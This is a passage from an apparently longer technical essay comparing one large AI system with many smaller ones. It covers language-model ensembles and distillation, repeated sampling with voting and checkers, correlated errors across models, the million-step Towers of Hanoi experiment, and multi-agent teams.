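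Chimpanzees also have few social contacts. Derex and Mesoudi report an estimate that a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer interacts with more than 300 adults of the same sex. Comparing the species can't show how much of the difference in culture comes from brains and how much from contact. The two causes may not be separate, since maintaining relationships with hundreds of people probably takes a capable brain.

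Some archaeological evidence suggests that changes in the brain don't fully explain modern behaviour. Signs of this behaviour appeared at several African sites by 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. *The acheulean handaxe* points out that an improvement in the brain around 100,000 years ago could explain why they appeared but not why they disappeared. A fall in population could explain the loss, but the population record is unclear. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that put Europe's cultural transition at a time when its population was unusually small.

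How knowledge was accumulated is also weak evidence about who can use it now. In a comment on Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy points out that an advanced AI would start with everything humanity has already learned. It may have taken billions of people to produce that knowledge, but a single system could inherit much of it without being nearly as large as that population.

Inheriting knowledge is also easier for computers. The loss α in Henrich's formula comes from imperfect learning, and copying a file causes almost no loss. If α were zero, there would be no critical population size, and even one learner could make progress. Extra learners would still find more improvements, but preserving knowledge wouldn't require a large population. However, a perfect copy of a proof doesn't enable a reader to do anything new if they can't follow it.

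## One larger language model or several smaller ones trained separately

Language models allow a cleaner comparison between one large system and several small ones than brains or societies do. Developers can train models of different sizes on the same text, count their parameters and computation, and compare the results on a single measure, the loss. They can also train several small models separately and average their predictions. The models don't communicate, so miscommunication can't affect the result.

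Researchers usually give the loss in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms, so a loss of 3.43 nats corresponds to a choice between 31 equally likely tokens.

### Why plentiful text favours one larger model

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth power law as its parameters, training text or training compute grow. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the scaling law described earlier with an added term for text:

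*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β,

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *a*/*N*^α is the error from having too few parameters, and *b*/*D*^β is the error from having too little text. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34, so doubling the parameters reduces the error from model size by about 21 percent.

Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and text together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, to make the best use of a given amount of compute. A developer with four times the compute can train a model with twice the parameters on twice the text. If β is about the same as α, both kinds of error fall by 21 percent.

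The same compute could instead train four models of the original size, each on the original amount of text. None of the four would be better than the original model, so any improvement would have to come from averaging them. Giving each one different text makes little difference, because a single larger model could learn from more of that text than any one of the four.

This argument assumes that there is more text to use. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used to train language models grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 percent. If so, developers will increasingly have more compute than they can use on new text.

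### What averaging removes

Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4. Their losses are 0.11 and 0.92 nats, or 0.51 on average. An ensemble that averages their probabilities gives the token 0.65, for a loss of 0.43. On this token the ensemble does better than the average of its members but worse than its better member. If the two models' probabilities are reversed on the next token, each model has an average loss of 0.51 over both tokens, while the ensemble's is 0.43, lower than either.

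If both models had instead given the correct token a probability of 0.6, averaging would have changed nothing. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use this difference to split a model's avoidable error into two parts:

average member's loss − *E* = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − *E*).

They call the part in the first brackets the spread. It measures how much averaging helps, and it is zero if the members always agree. The part in the second brackets is the error that remains after averaging. In a very large ensemble, this is the error all members share, which can come from patterns that models of their size can't represent or from misleading training text. As with averaged estimates in general, averaging *S* members removes about 1 − 1/*S* of the error that averaging an unlimited number would remove,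 so two members achieve about half of the possible gain.

In practice, researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result so the probabilities add to one. This changes the numbers slightly, but the same split applies.

### Training repeatedly on the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested what happens when text is scarce but compute is not. They trained models of between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the text several times. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, that much text is enough for a model of only 10 million parameters.

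With the usual training settings, too many passes over the same text or too many parameters made the models worse at predicting new text. Repetition can make a model memorise details that don't appear elsewhere. The researchers reduced this problem with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights a little at every training step. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value.

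With this adjustment, larger models were consistently better, but the gains soon ran out. The losses closely followed the curve

3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02,

with *N* in billions. According to this curve, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 nats of the best that any larger model could do.

Ensembles had a lower limit. Their members had the same design and were trained on the same text, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text.

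| How the 200 million tokens are used | Loss in nats | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model with the usual weight decay | 3.75 | 43 |
| Ever larger single models, well tuned | 3.43 | 31 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 | 28 |
| The same, with members tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | 26 |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 | 24 |

All rows except the first show projected limits, but an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a lower loss than the projected limit for single models. The members have to be large enough, because even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than a very large single model.

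The best ensemble members were not the best models on their own. Kim, Kotha and colleagues got the lower limit of 3.27 by giving each member twice as many passes through the text and half the weight decay. A single model with 300 million parameters trained this way had a loss of 3.71, worse than the 3.57 of one tuned to work alone, but eight models trained this way reached 3.32 together. The extra passes apparently taught each model more about the text but also added mistakes particular to that model, and averaging removed many of them.

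One theory, from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that training data often contain several clues, each enough for most predictions. A single model tends to learn one clue and not the others, while separately trained models may learn different ones. For example, one model might recognise a recipe by its ingredients and another by its layout. Only the second model would then fail to recognise a recipe with an unusual layout.

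The projected limits come from only four model sizes and at most five members per ensemble, so they could be somewhat wrong. Repeating the single-model estimate with different random seeds changed it by at most 0.02 nats, much less than the gap between 3.43 and 3.27. The advantage also persisted with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text, but this is very little for a large language model.

The researchers also tried ensembles with an existing 3-billion-parameter model, which they trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaging eight versions raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 35.8 to 40.6 percent. A single version trained on 73 billion tokens using the original developers' settings scored 39.2 percent. The ensemble needed far less text, but it used about eight times as much compute to answer each question.

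Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar advantage for ensembles. They trained models for up to 40 passes over 100 million tokens. An ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, which has as many parameters as the four together. This means the ensemble gave the correct token about 17 percent more probability on a typical prediction. Across six sizes and shapes of member model, ensembles of four beat the corresponding larger models by 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

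Making the model larger helped little in this experiment. According to a simple fit to the results, doubling the number of parameters reduced the avoidable error by less than 2 percent, while doubling the amount of text reduced it by about 11 percent. Larger models also started to get worse after fewer passes through the text. The smallest model did best after 21 passes and the largest after 6.

Ensembles could train for longer, and those with four members did best after roughly 45 percent more passes than a single model. Yang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical version of the problem to show why this might happen. In this version, the errors particular to one model keep growing late in training, while the errors that all members share stay bounded. Averaging the members reduces their individual errors, which are the ones that extra passes add.

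Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, so their larger models may have done worse than they needed to. In Kim, Kotha and colleagues' experiment, stronger weight decay lowered the best loss for single models from 3.75 to a projected 3.43, a drop twice as large as the ensembles' 0.16-nat advantage in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and text, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but better tuning could well remove part of that advantage. Kim, Kotha and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they tuned the single models carefully and the ensembles still did better.

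### Distilling an ensemble into one model

An ensemble normally has to run all its members for every prediction. Distillation avoids this by training a single "student" model on text that the ensemble's members have generated. Kim, Kotha and colleagues distilled eight models into a student the size of one of them, in three steps:

1. They trained the eight models on the original 200 million tokens.
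2. They had the models generate about 10 billion tokens of new text.
3. They trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of one part original text to nine parts generated text.

The student had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best normally trained model of its size. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement while using an eighth of the compute for each prediction. Its loss was also lower than 3.43, the projected limit for ever larger single models.

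A network with 300 million parameters could evidently hold most of what the eight models had collectively learned, but ordinary training didn't find the weights to do so. Training the models separately helped, but most of the benefit remained when a single model replaced them. This loosely resembles Derex and Boyd's experiment on virtual remedies, where pairs who worked apart for a while found more ingredients, which someone then had to combine.

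The benefit may not require many models. In a second experiment, Kim, Kotha and colleagues distilled a single 300-million-parameter teacher, with a loss of 3.71, into a student of the same size, which reached a loss of 3.43. Distilling one model therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement from distilling eight (0.14 of 0.21 nats). In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, this is a hidden ensemble, because the student starts from new random weights and can learn clues that its teacher missed.

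The student learns from the original text as well as the text its teacher generates, so it can do better than its only teacher. When the researchers left the original text out, the student's loss was 4.07, much worse than the teacher's. The generated text adds no information about real language, since processing data can't add any, but it seems to help the student make better use of the information in the original text.

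Distillation takes a lot of extra training. The student model distilled from the eight models processed 33 billion tokens, counting repeats, or about 160 times the size of the original collection. The extra training makes sense when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, or when so many people will use the finished model that savings on each prediction matter most.

### Ensembles and larger models at the same budget

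The results so far come from training on small amounts of heavily reused text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models trained under more ordinary conditions, including several public families and their own family of models that predict text one character at a time. Within each family, they measured how the spread and the shared error changed with model size.

Both the spread between models and their shared error fell as models grew, but the shared error fell faster. In the public families, the spread fell roughly as 1/*N*^0.12 to 1/*N*^0.20, and the shared error as 1/*N*^0.24 to 1/*N*^0.33. Larger models of the same family disagree less, but their disagreements account for a growing share of their remaining error. Even so, if these trends continue to a trillion parameters, an unlimited ensemble would remove only 13 to 33 percent of the avoidable error, depending on the family.

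Most of the ensembles did worse than the larger single model when total parameters or training compute were equal. The character-level models show this clearly because they all trained on the same amount of text. The losses below are in nats per byte, so they are much lower than losses per token.

| Three smaller models | Ensemble's loss | One larger model | Its loss | Ensemble's gain as a share of the larger model's |
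|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million parameters each (19.4 million in total) | 0.918 | 21.4 million | 0.859 | 29% |
| 50.7 million parameters each (152 million in total) | 0.795 | 170 million | 0.764 | 36% |

The last column compares each improvement with the loss of a single smaller model. This is more informative than the raw gap, which would shrink anyway as all the losses approach the same lower limit. The larger models have a slight advantage because they have about 11 percent more parameters than the ensembles. Even so, averaging three models gave only about a third of the improvement that one larger model gave, though that share rose with size.

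Another of their comparisons shows why it matters whether the single model can train on more text. Two models with 371 million parameters each did slightly better than one with 759 million parameters trained on the same 29 billion tokens. But the same compute could also have trained a somewhat smaller model on more text. The pair had no clear advantage over a model with 598 million parameters trained on 37 billion tokens. The researchers took these models from intermediate points in their training, so fully trained ones might compare differently.

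Ensembles did better on unusual material such as chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, where many of them beat larger single models. Some of the models had seen little of this material in training, and their predictions differed more than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times as much. Averaging several models may therefore be most useful when the task is unlike what any of them has learned.

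### Where the crossover might be

If the spread really falls more slowly than the error from model size, ensembles should overtake larger models at some size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a formula for this point. For *S* models with *N* parameters each, against one model with *SN* parameters trained on the same text, the argument goes as follows:

1. The error from model size is *a*/*N*^α for one of the small models.
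2. For the large model it is *a*/(*SN*)^α, so choosing the large model lowers the loss by *a*(1 − *S*^(−α)) × *N*^(−α).
3. An unlimited ensemble would lower the loss by *c*/*N*^γ, and *S* members lower it by (1 − 1/*S*) × *c* × *N*^(−γ).
4. The ensemble wins if its reduction is larger. When α is greater than γ, this happens once *N* exceeds

*N*\* = [(*a*/*c*) × (1 − *S*^(−α)) / (1 − 1/*S*)]^(1/(α − γ)).

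Suppose α is 0.30 and γ is 0.15, and there are two members. With *N* in billions, the ratio *a*/*c* compares the error from model size with the largest possible gain from averaging, for a model of one billion parameters. If the ratio is 5, then

*N*\* = (5 × 0.188 / 0.5)^(1/0.15) = 1.88^6.67 ≈ 67,

so the pair wins when each member has more than about 67 billion parameters. If the ratio is 10, the crossover is near 6.8 trillion.

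Doubling the ratio moves the crossover by a factor of about 100, because the small difference between the exponents turns into a large power. Modest changes to γ matter too:

| Ratio *a*/*c* | α | γ | Crossover, parameters per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.7 billion |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 23 billion |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 67 billion |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 540 billion |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 6.8 trillion |

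If fresh text is available, the same compute can train a single model with about 1.4 times the parameters on 1.4 times the text, instead of one with twice the parameters on the same text. In the example with a ratio of 5, this moves the crossover from 67 billion to 93 billion.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' forecasts are similarly uncertain. For two Pythia models trained on the same text as the larger model, they put the crossover between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For another model family, at equal training compute, their range is 20 billion to 750 billion. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about *E*, the unavoidable loss. They leave out other errors in the fitted curves and the possibility that the curves stop holding at larger sizes.

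A pair of models achieves half of the possible gain from averaging, so it beats one model of twice the size if an unlimited ensemble could remove more than a share 2(1 − 2^(−α)) of the error that depends on model size. This share is about 38 percent if α is 0.30. For Pythia, a simple fit that treats all avoidable error as falling with size gives an α of 0.19, so the required share is about 25 percent. The projected share at a trillion parameters is 19 percent, which is consistent with a crossover above that size.

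The two curves can't both continue forever, because the spread is only part of the total avoidable error and would eventually exceed it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested another pair of formulas that avoids this problem and fits the data about equally well. The evidence that averaging becomes relatively more useful as models grow seems fairly good, since the trend appears in several families. But it doesn't support a confident prediction of when, or even whether, ensembles will overtake larger models on ordinary text.

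### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model is in some ways between one large model and several small ones. Some of its layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and the router chooses four, each token uses only a sixteenth of the experts' parameters. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

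A mixture-of-experts model can have many parameters in total but need relatively little compute to run. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' tests on recent web text, its loss was 0.366 nats per byte, compared with 0.395 for Qwen2.5-72B, which uses all of its 72 billion parameters for each token. The two models' developers used different training text and methods, so the use of experts may not explain the difference. A mixture-of-experts model also needs enough memory for all its experts, including those not in use.

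The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are specialised parts of one model, not separate models. They share the layers before and after them, and pass on internal states instead of written messages. The model therefore counts as one system under the rule that parts form one system when each can use the others' internal states before its next step.

Joint training makes this specialisation possible. At each step, the training procedure compares the whole model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every part that contributed, taking the other parts' contributions into account. One expert can then become good at computer code while another handles names, and neither needs its own copy of everything else the model knows. The members of an ensemble are trained separately, so each has to learn basic grammar for itself, much as every ant needs its own circuits for walking.

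But joint training also removes much of the benefit of averaging. In a preliminary experiment, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained ten models together, adjusting them all based on their combined prediction. The ten did only 0.02 nats better than a single model, whereas eight models trained separately did 0.25 nats better than the best single model of the same size. A plausible explanation is that once some of the ten have learned a pattern, the combined prediction is already good, so the others receive little correction and don't learn it.

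The ten models had no router and ran on every token, so the experiment did not test a real mixture-of-experts model. Kim, Kotha and colleagues suspect that such models would also lack the benefits of separate training, but leave the question to future experiments.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested a compromise in which two models share the early part of their training and then continue separately. The models quickly become more alike as the shared part grows. Sharing the first half of training saves a quarter of the pair's training compute, but by their fitted curve it removes about 63 percent of the spread between the models, and sharing the first 90 percent removes about 82 percent.

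They also tried to make up for the shared training by rewarding one model for disagreeing with the other. The spread more than doubled, but the models became less accurate, which cancelled nearly all of the extra gain. Averaging seems to need models that differ because each has learned something the others have not, and pushing their predictions apart doesn't provide that.

Separate training also makes models hard to merge. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tried averaging the weights of separately trained models instead of their predictions, and the merged models scored close to chance on the benchmarks. Two networks can make similar predictions with differently arranged weights, so a weight in one need not correspond to the weight in the same position in the other. When the researchers instead trained copies of a single trained model further on mathematics, averaging the copies' weights worked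 slightly better than averaging their predictions.

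## Many attempts by a small model or few by a large one

An ensemble needs several trained models, but someone with only one model can still scale out by asking it the same question many times. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. This is the simplest form of scaling out, since the copies of the model exchange no messages and need no further training. Someone still has to turn the many answers into one, and the quality of the final answer depends heavily on how well they do it.

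### Ten attempts at one question

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts is right, which researchers call coverage, is 1 − 0.8^*k*, or 89 percent for ten attempts. Coverage is the success rate of someone who can always recognise a right answer among the attempts.

Someone who can't do that might choose the most common answer. How often that answer is right depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If no two wrong attempts ever agree, the right answer needs only two votes to win, and a vote among ten attempts is right about 65 percent of the time. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time, perhaps because the question is easy to misread, the vote is right only about 25 percent of the time, and more attempts eventually make it worse.

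The third option is a checker, such as a set of software tests or another language model. Suppose 20 percent of the model's attempts are right, and the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then 18 percent of all attempts are right and accepted, and 8 percent are wrong and accepted. If the user submits a random accepted answer, it is right 69 percent of the time (18/26), however many attempts the model makes.

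| Attempts | At least one is right | Vote, if wrong answers never agree | Vote, with one common wrong answer | Checker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 25% | 66% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 2% | 69% |

### Coverage and its limits

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, keeps rising over thousands of attempts. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one. However, the same tests both selected the successful attempts and graded them, and a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests.

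Without a reliable checker, most of the gain from more attempts disappeared. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, got at least one right answer on 82.9 percent of the problems with 100 attempts and 98.4 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing an answer by voting or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) raised the share of problems solved from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the answers are often short. Even a model with only 160 million parameters, which solved 0.27 percent of the problems with one attempt, got at least one right answer on 57 percent of them with 10,000.

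Coverage also rises more slowly than the simple formula predicts, because problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the mathematics samples and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96 percent coverage. Measured coverage was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

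### Imperfect checkers

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, and then ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For several models, a program that had passed the standard tests was still less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt, so they couldn't match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

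Extra attempts can even make things worse if a faulty program harms its user. A problem that a model has failed many times is probably hard for it, so a later program that passes is more likely to be faulty. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. When a bug did more damage than a correct program was worth, the best number could be zero.

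Iyengar reports a pattern that seems opposite, but the two findings are compatible. The tests wrongly accepted 1.5 percent of the faulty programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o, but a strong model writes far fewer faulty programs. Suppose the strong model is right 90 percent of the time and the weak one 10 percent, and the tests accept every correct program. At Iyengar's rates of wrong acceptance, about 3 percent of the strong model's accepted programs are faulty, compared with 12 percent of the weak model's.

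Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, so the final results hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine judgments raised accuracy by 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

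### Small and large models at the same budget

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters uses as much compute as nearly nine by a model with 8 billion. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal compute, the smaller Llama 3 model solved a larger share of problems in at least one attempt on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one was almost always better at competitive programming. At the prices of the time, five attempts at each software bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt at each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent and cost $51.

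Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included the compute used in training. They fitted formulas to 106 models and asked which size would do best with one fixed amount of compute for training and another for answering. They found that it was a much smaller model than usual, trained on far more text than the standard 20 tokens per parameter and then run many times. The models of this kind that they trained did better than conventionally trained ones. But all of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. That scoring assumes a perfect checker that uses no compute, which favours the small model.

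Small models do much worse when there is no such checker. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference on language processing, compared ways of combining answers on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from many fields. In the debate method, agents revise their answers after reading each other's. In the layered method, several copies of a model answer, the next layer of copies reads and combines those answers, and a final copy writes the result.

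| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, one answer | 64.3% |
| The same, vote among ten answers | 68.7% |
| The same, debate between four agents | 70.0% |
| The same, five copies and four layers | 71.4% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, any method | Below 53% |

The most elaborate set-ups with the smaller model used more compute than a single answer from the larger one, yet scored more than 11 points lower. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, which leaves the order of the three combination methods uncertain but not the difference between the two model sizes. Adding small models could also make a team worse. Three copies of the larger model in two layers scored 70.1 percent, while three large and two small models in four layers scored 67.5 percent.

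Extra compute helped most on hard questions. On questions the large model got right less than a quarter of the time, using 15 to 20 times the compute raised accuracy from 8.4 to 17.4 percent, while accuracy on easy questions rose by only about 2 points. Wunderlich and colleagues used compressed versions of Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which do not reason at length before answering. They note that compression may have hurt the small model more. Newer models could give a different result.

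Some evidence favors small models. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that among models that answer questions about images, small ones gained most from extra compute and could outperform larger ones, although the extra compute reduced accuracy on tests of perception alone. The size of the budget also matters. In Iyengar's comparisons on mathematics problems with a simulated checker, the smallest budget did not cover even one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model, while three attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model solved 36 percent of the problems. With large budgets, always using the strongest model was nearly the best choice.

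Many attempts by a small model seem worthwhile mainly when the model solves the problem at least occasionally and someone can reliably tell when it has.

### Different models, same mistakes

Copies of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so a natural remedy is to combine different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much different models' mistakes differ by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

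Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The models most worth having in a team therefore share the most mistakes. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, it also marked shared mistakes as correct, which led it to overrate models weaker than itself.

Later work suggests that voting among different models often improves accuracy little or not at all. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, though that figure includes lucky guesses. Shared mistakes may not fully explain the vote's lower accuracy, since weaker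 models' votes counted as much as stronger models' votes.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images. Voting reached 86.7 percent accuracy, compared with 86.3 percent for the best single model. Five of the 17 belonged to one family and sometimes outvoted a correct answer because they made the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three judges was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge.

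The gain from a mixture is limited by the share of questions, β, that all its models get wrong, because any method that selects one of their answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. β is zero if either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each question, but 25 percent if either exactly one or all three are wrong.

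Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The measured figure represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent. A low β doesn't guarantee a gain, because someone still has to work out which model is right. Programs that Chen trained to choose a model for each question did little better than always using the best single model, and some did worse.

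Adding a different model helps more than adding another copy of the same one if the two models are about equally good and fail on different questions. But assuming that their failures are independent exaggerates the benefit. For one pair of models, Iyengar calculated that mixing them would have gained 5 points if their failures had been independent. The actual gain was 1.6.

### A million steps without a mistake

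Voting works much better when a task consists of easy steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe the Towers of Hanoi experiment mentioned earlier. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. There are three pegs, only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small model, completed all of them as follows:

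1. Each call to the model contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replied with the next move and the new position.
3. A program discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program repeated the question until one reply was three votes ahead of every other, and passed the winning position to the next call.

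If the model is right with probability *p* and has only one wrong alternative, a vote that requires a lead of *k* chooses the right move with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). With one mistake per thousand attempts, a small increase in the lead makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required | Mistakes per step | Chance of completing every step correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
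| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for *s* steps grows roughly as *s* ln *s*. At the same error rate, a 95 percent chance of success requires a lead of two for a thousand steps and three for a million. The million-step task therefore takes about 1,500 times as much computation as the thousand-step one.

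Giving each call more steps makes the cost grow exponentially, because two replies count as the same vote only if they agree on every move. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, calls of 1,000 steps would cost nearly twice as much in total as calls of one step, and calls of 10,000 steps nearly 15,000 times as much. These figures assume that the model makes no more mistakes per step in a long reply than in a short one, which favors long replies.

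The experiment depended above all on knowing in advance how to divide the task. The researchers supplied the steps and the strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each step needed very little information, and the correct move was always the most likely reply. The researchers also knew the correct answers, so they could measure each model's error rate on a sample of steps before choosing the model and the lead.

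Mistakes also had to be close to independent. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong in both runs. This differs sharply from the shared mistakes on law and mathematics questions, perhaps because errors on an easy step are mostly slips rather than misunderstandings. Some steps were still unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies helped, since they often came from confused reasoning.

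Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage" because a single model that writes out the whole solution fails long before the end. But their agents are copies of one model working in turn, which is hard to distinguish from a single agent that clears its context window after each move. An agent that could write and run a short program would not need the million calls, though the researchers ruled this out to test whether models can follow a long procedure.

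The result supports using a small model for easy steps. Error rates per step were similar for small models and for more advanced ones that reason before answering, and choosing GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars. It is less clear what happens when finding the steps is the hard part. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose and vote on ways to split the multiplication of large numbers into smaller tasks. They call the results promising, but multiplication is another task with a well-known method for breaking it into small steps.

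## Teams of language-model agents against a single agent

Agents that only vote on an answer cannot build on one another's work. Agents that exchange messages can divide a task, ask each other for missing facts and point out mistakes, but every message uses tokens and may leave out something important. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, each agent works alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
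- In a directed team, a lead agent divides up the task, collects the results and combines them, sometimes over several rounds.
- In a peer-to-peer team, every agent can message every other, and they debate until they settle on an answer.
- In a mixed team, there is a lead agent, but the others can also message each other directly.

### How a team handles one task

One benchmark in these experiments consists of research that a junior financial analyst might do. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the companies' official filings, and then other sources one at a time, but didn't cover enough of them. A directed team assigned news and regulation to one agent, filings to a second, and the effect on the business to a third. The lead agent then combined their findings.

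Suppose a filing says the merger will lapse unless regulators approve it by June, and a news article says they will probably approve it in August. A single agent that reads both has both passages in its context window and can notice the conflict. In the team, the agent that reads the filing may report the price and leave out the deadline, which seems unimportant without the news article. The other agent doesn't know about the deadline, so it may report only that approval is likely. The lead agent then receives two accurate summaries and has no reason to suspect that the merger is at risk of lapsing.

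Some tasks have no parts worth dividing among agents. In a benchmark based on the game Minecraft, a single agent built a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone on a grid and crafting the wall. A directed team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took no time, and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did useful work.

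### Results from 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% (independent) to +80.8% (directed) |
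| Web research | 31.8% | −35% (independent) to +9.2% (peer-to-peer) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% (independent) to +5.6% (peer-to-peer) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) to −2.1% (mixed) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% (directed), +1.7% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) to −39.1% (mixed) |

The largest relative gain, 80.8 percent, was a rise in the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3 percent, but results varied widely between tasks. Teams did well on financial analysis and badly on Minecraft planning. Kim and colleagues rated the two tasks as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), so complexity can't explain the difference. Their explanation is that an analyst can study revenue and costs separately, while each step in Minecraft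 changes what is available for the next.

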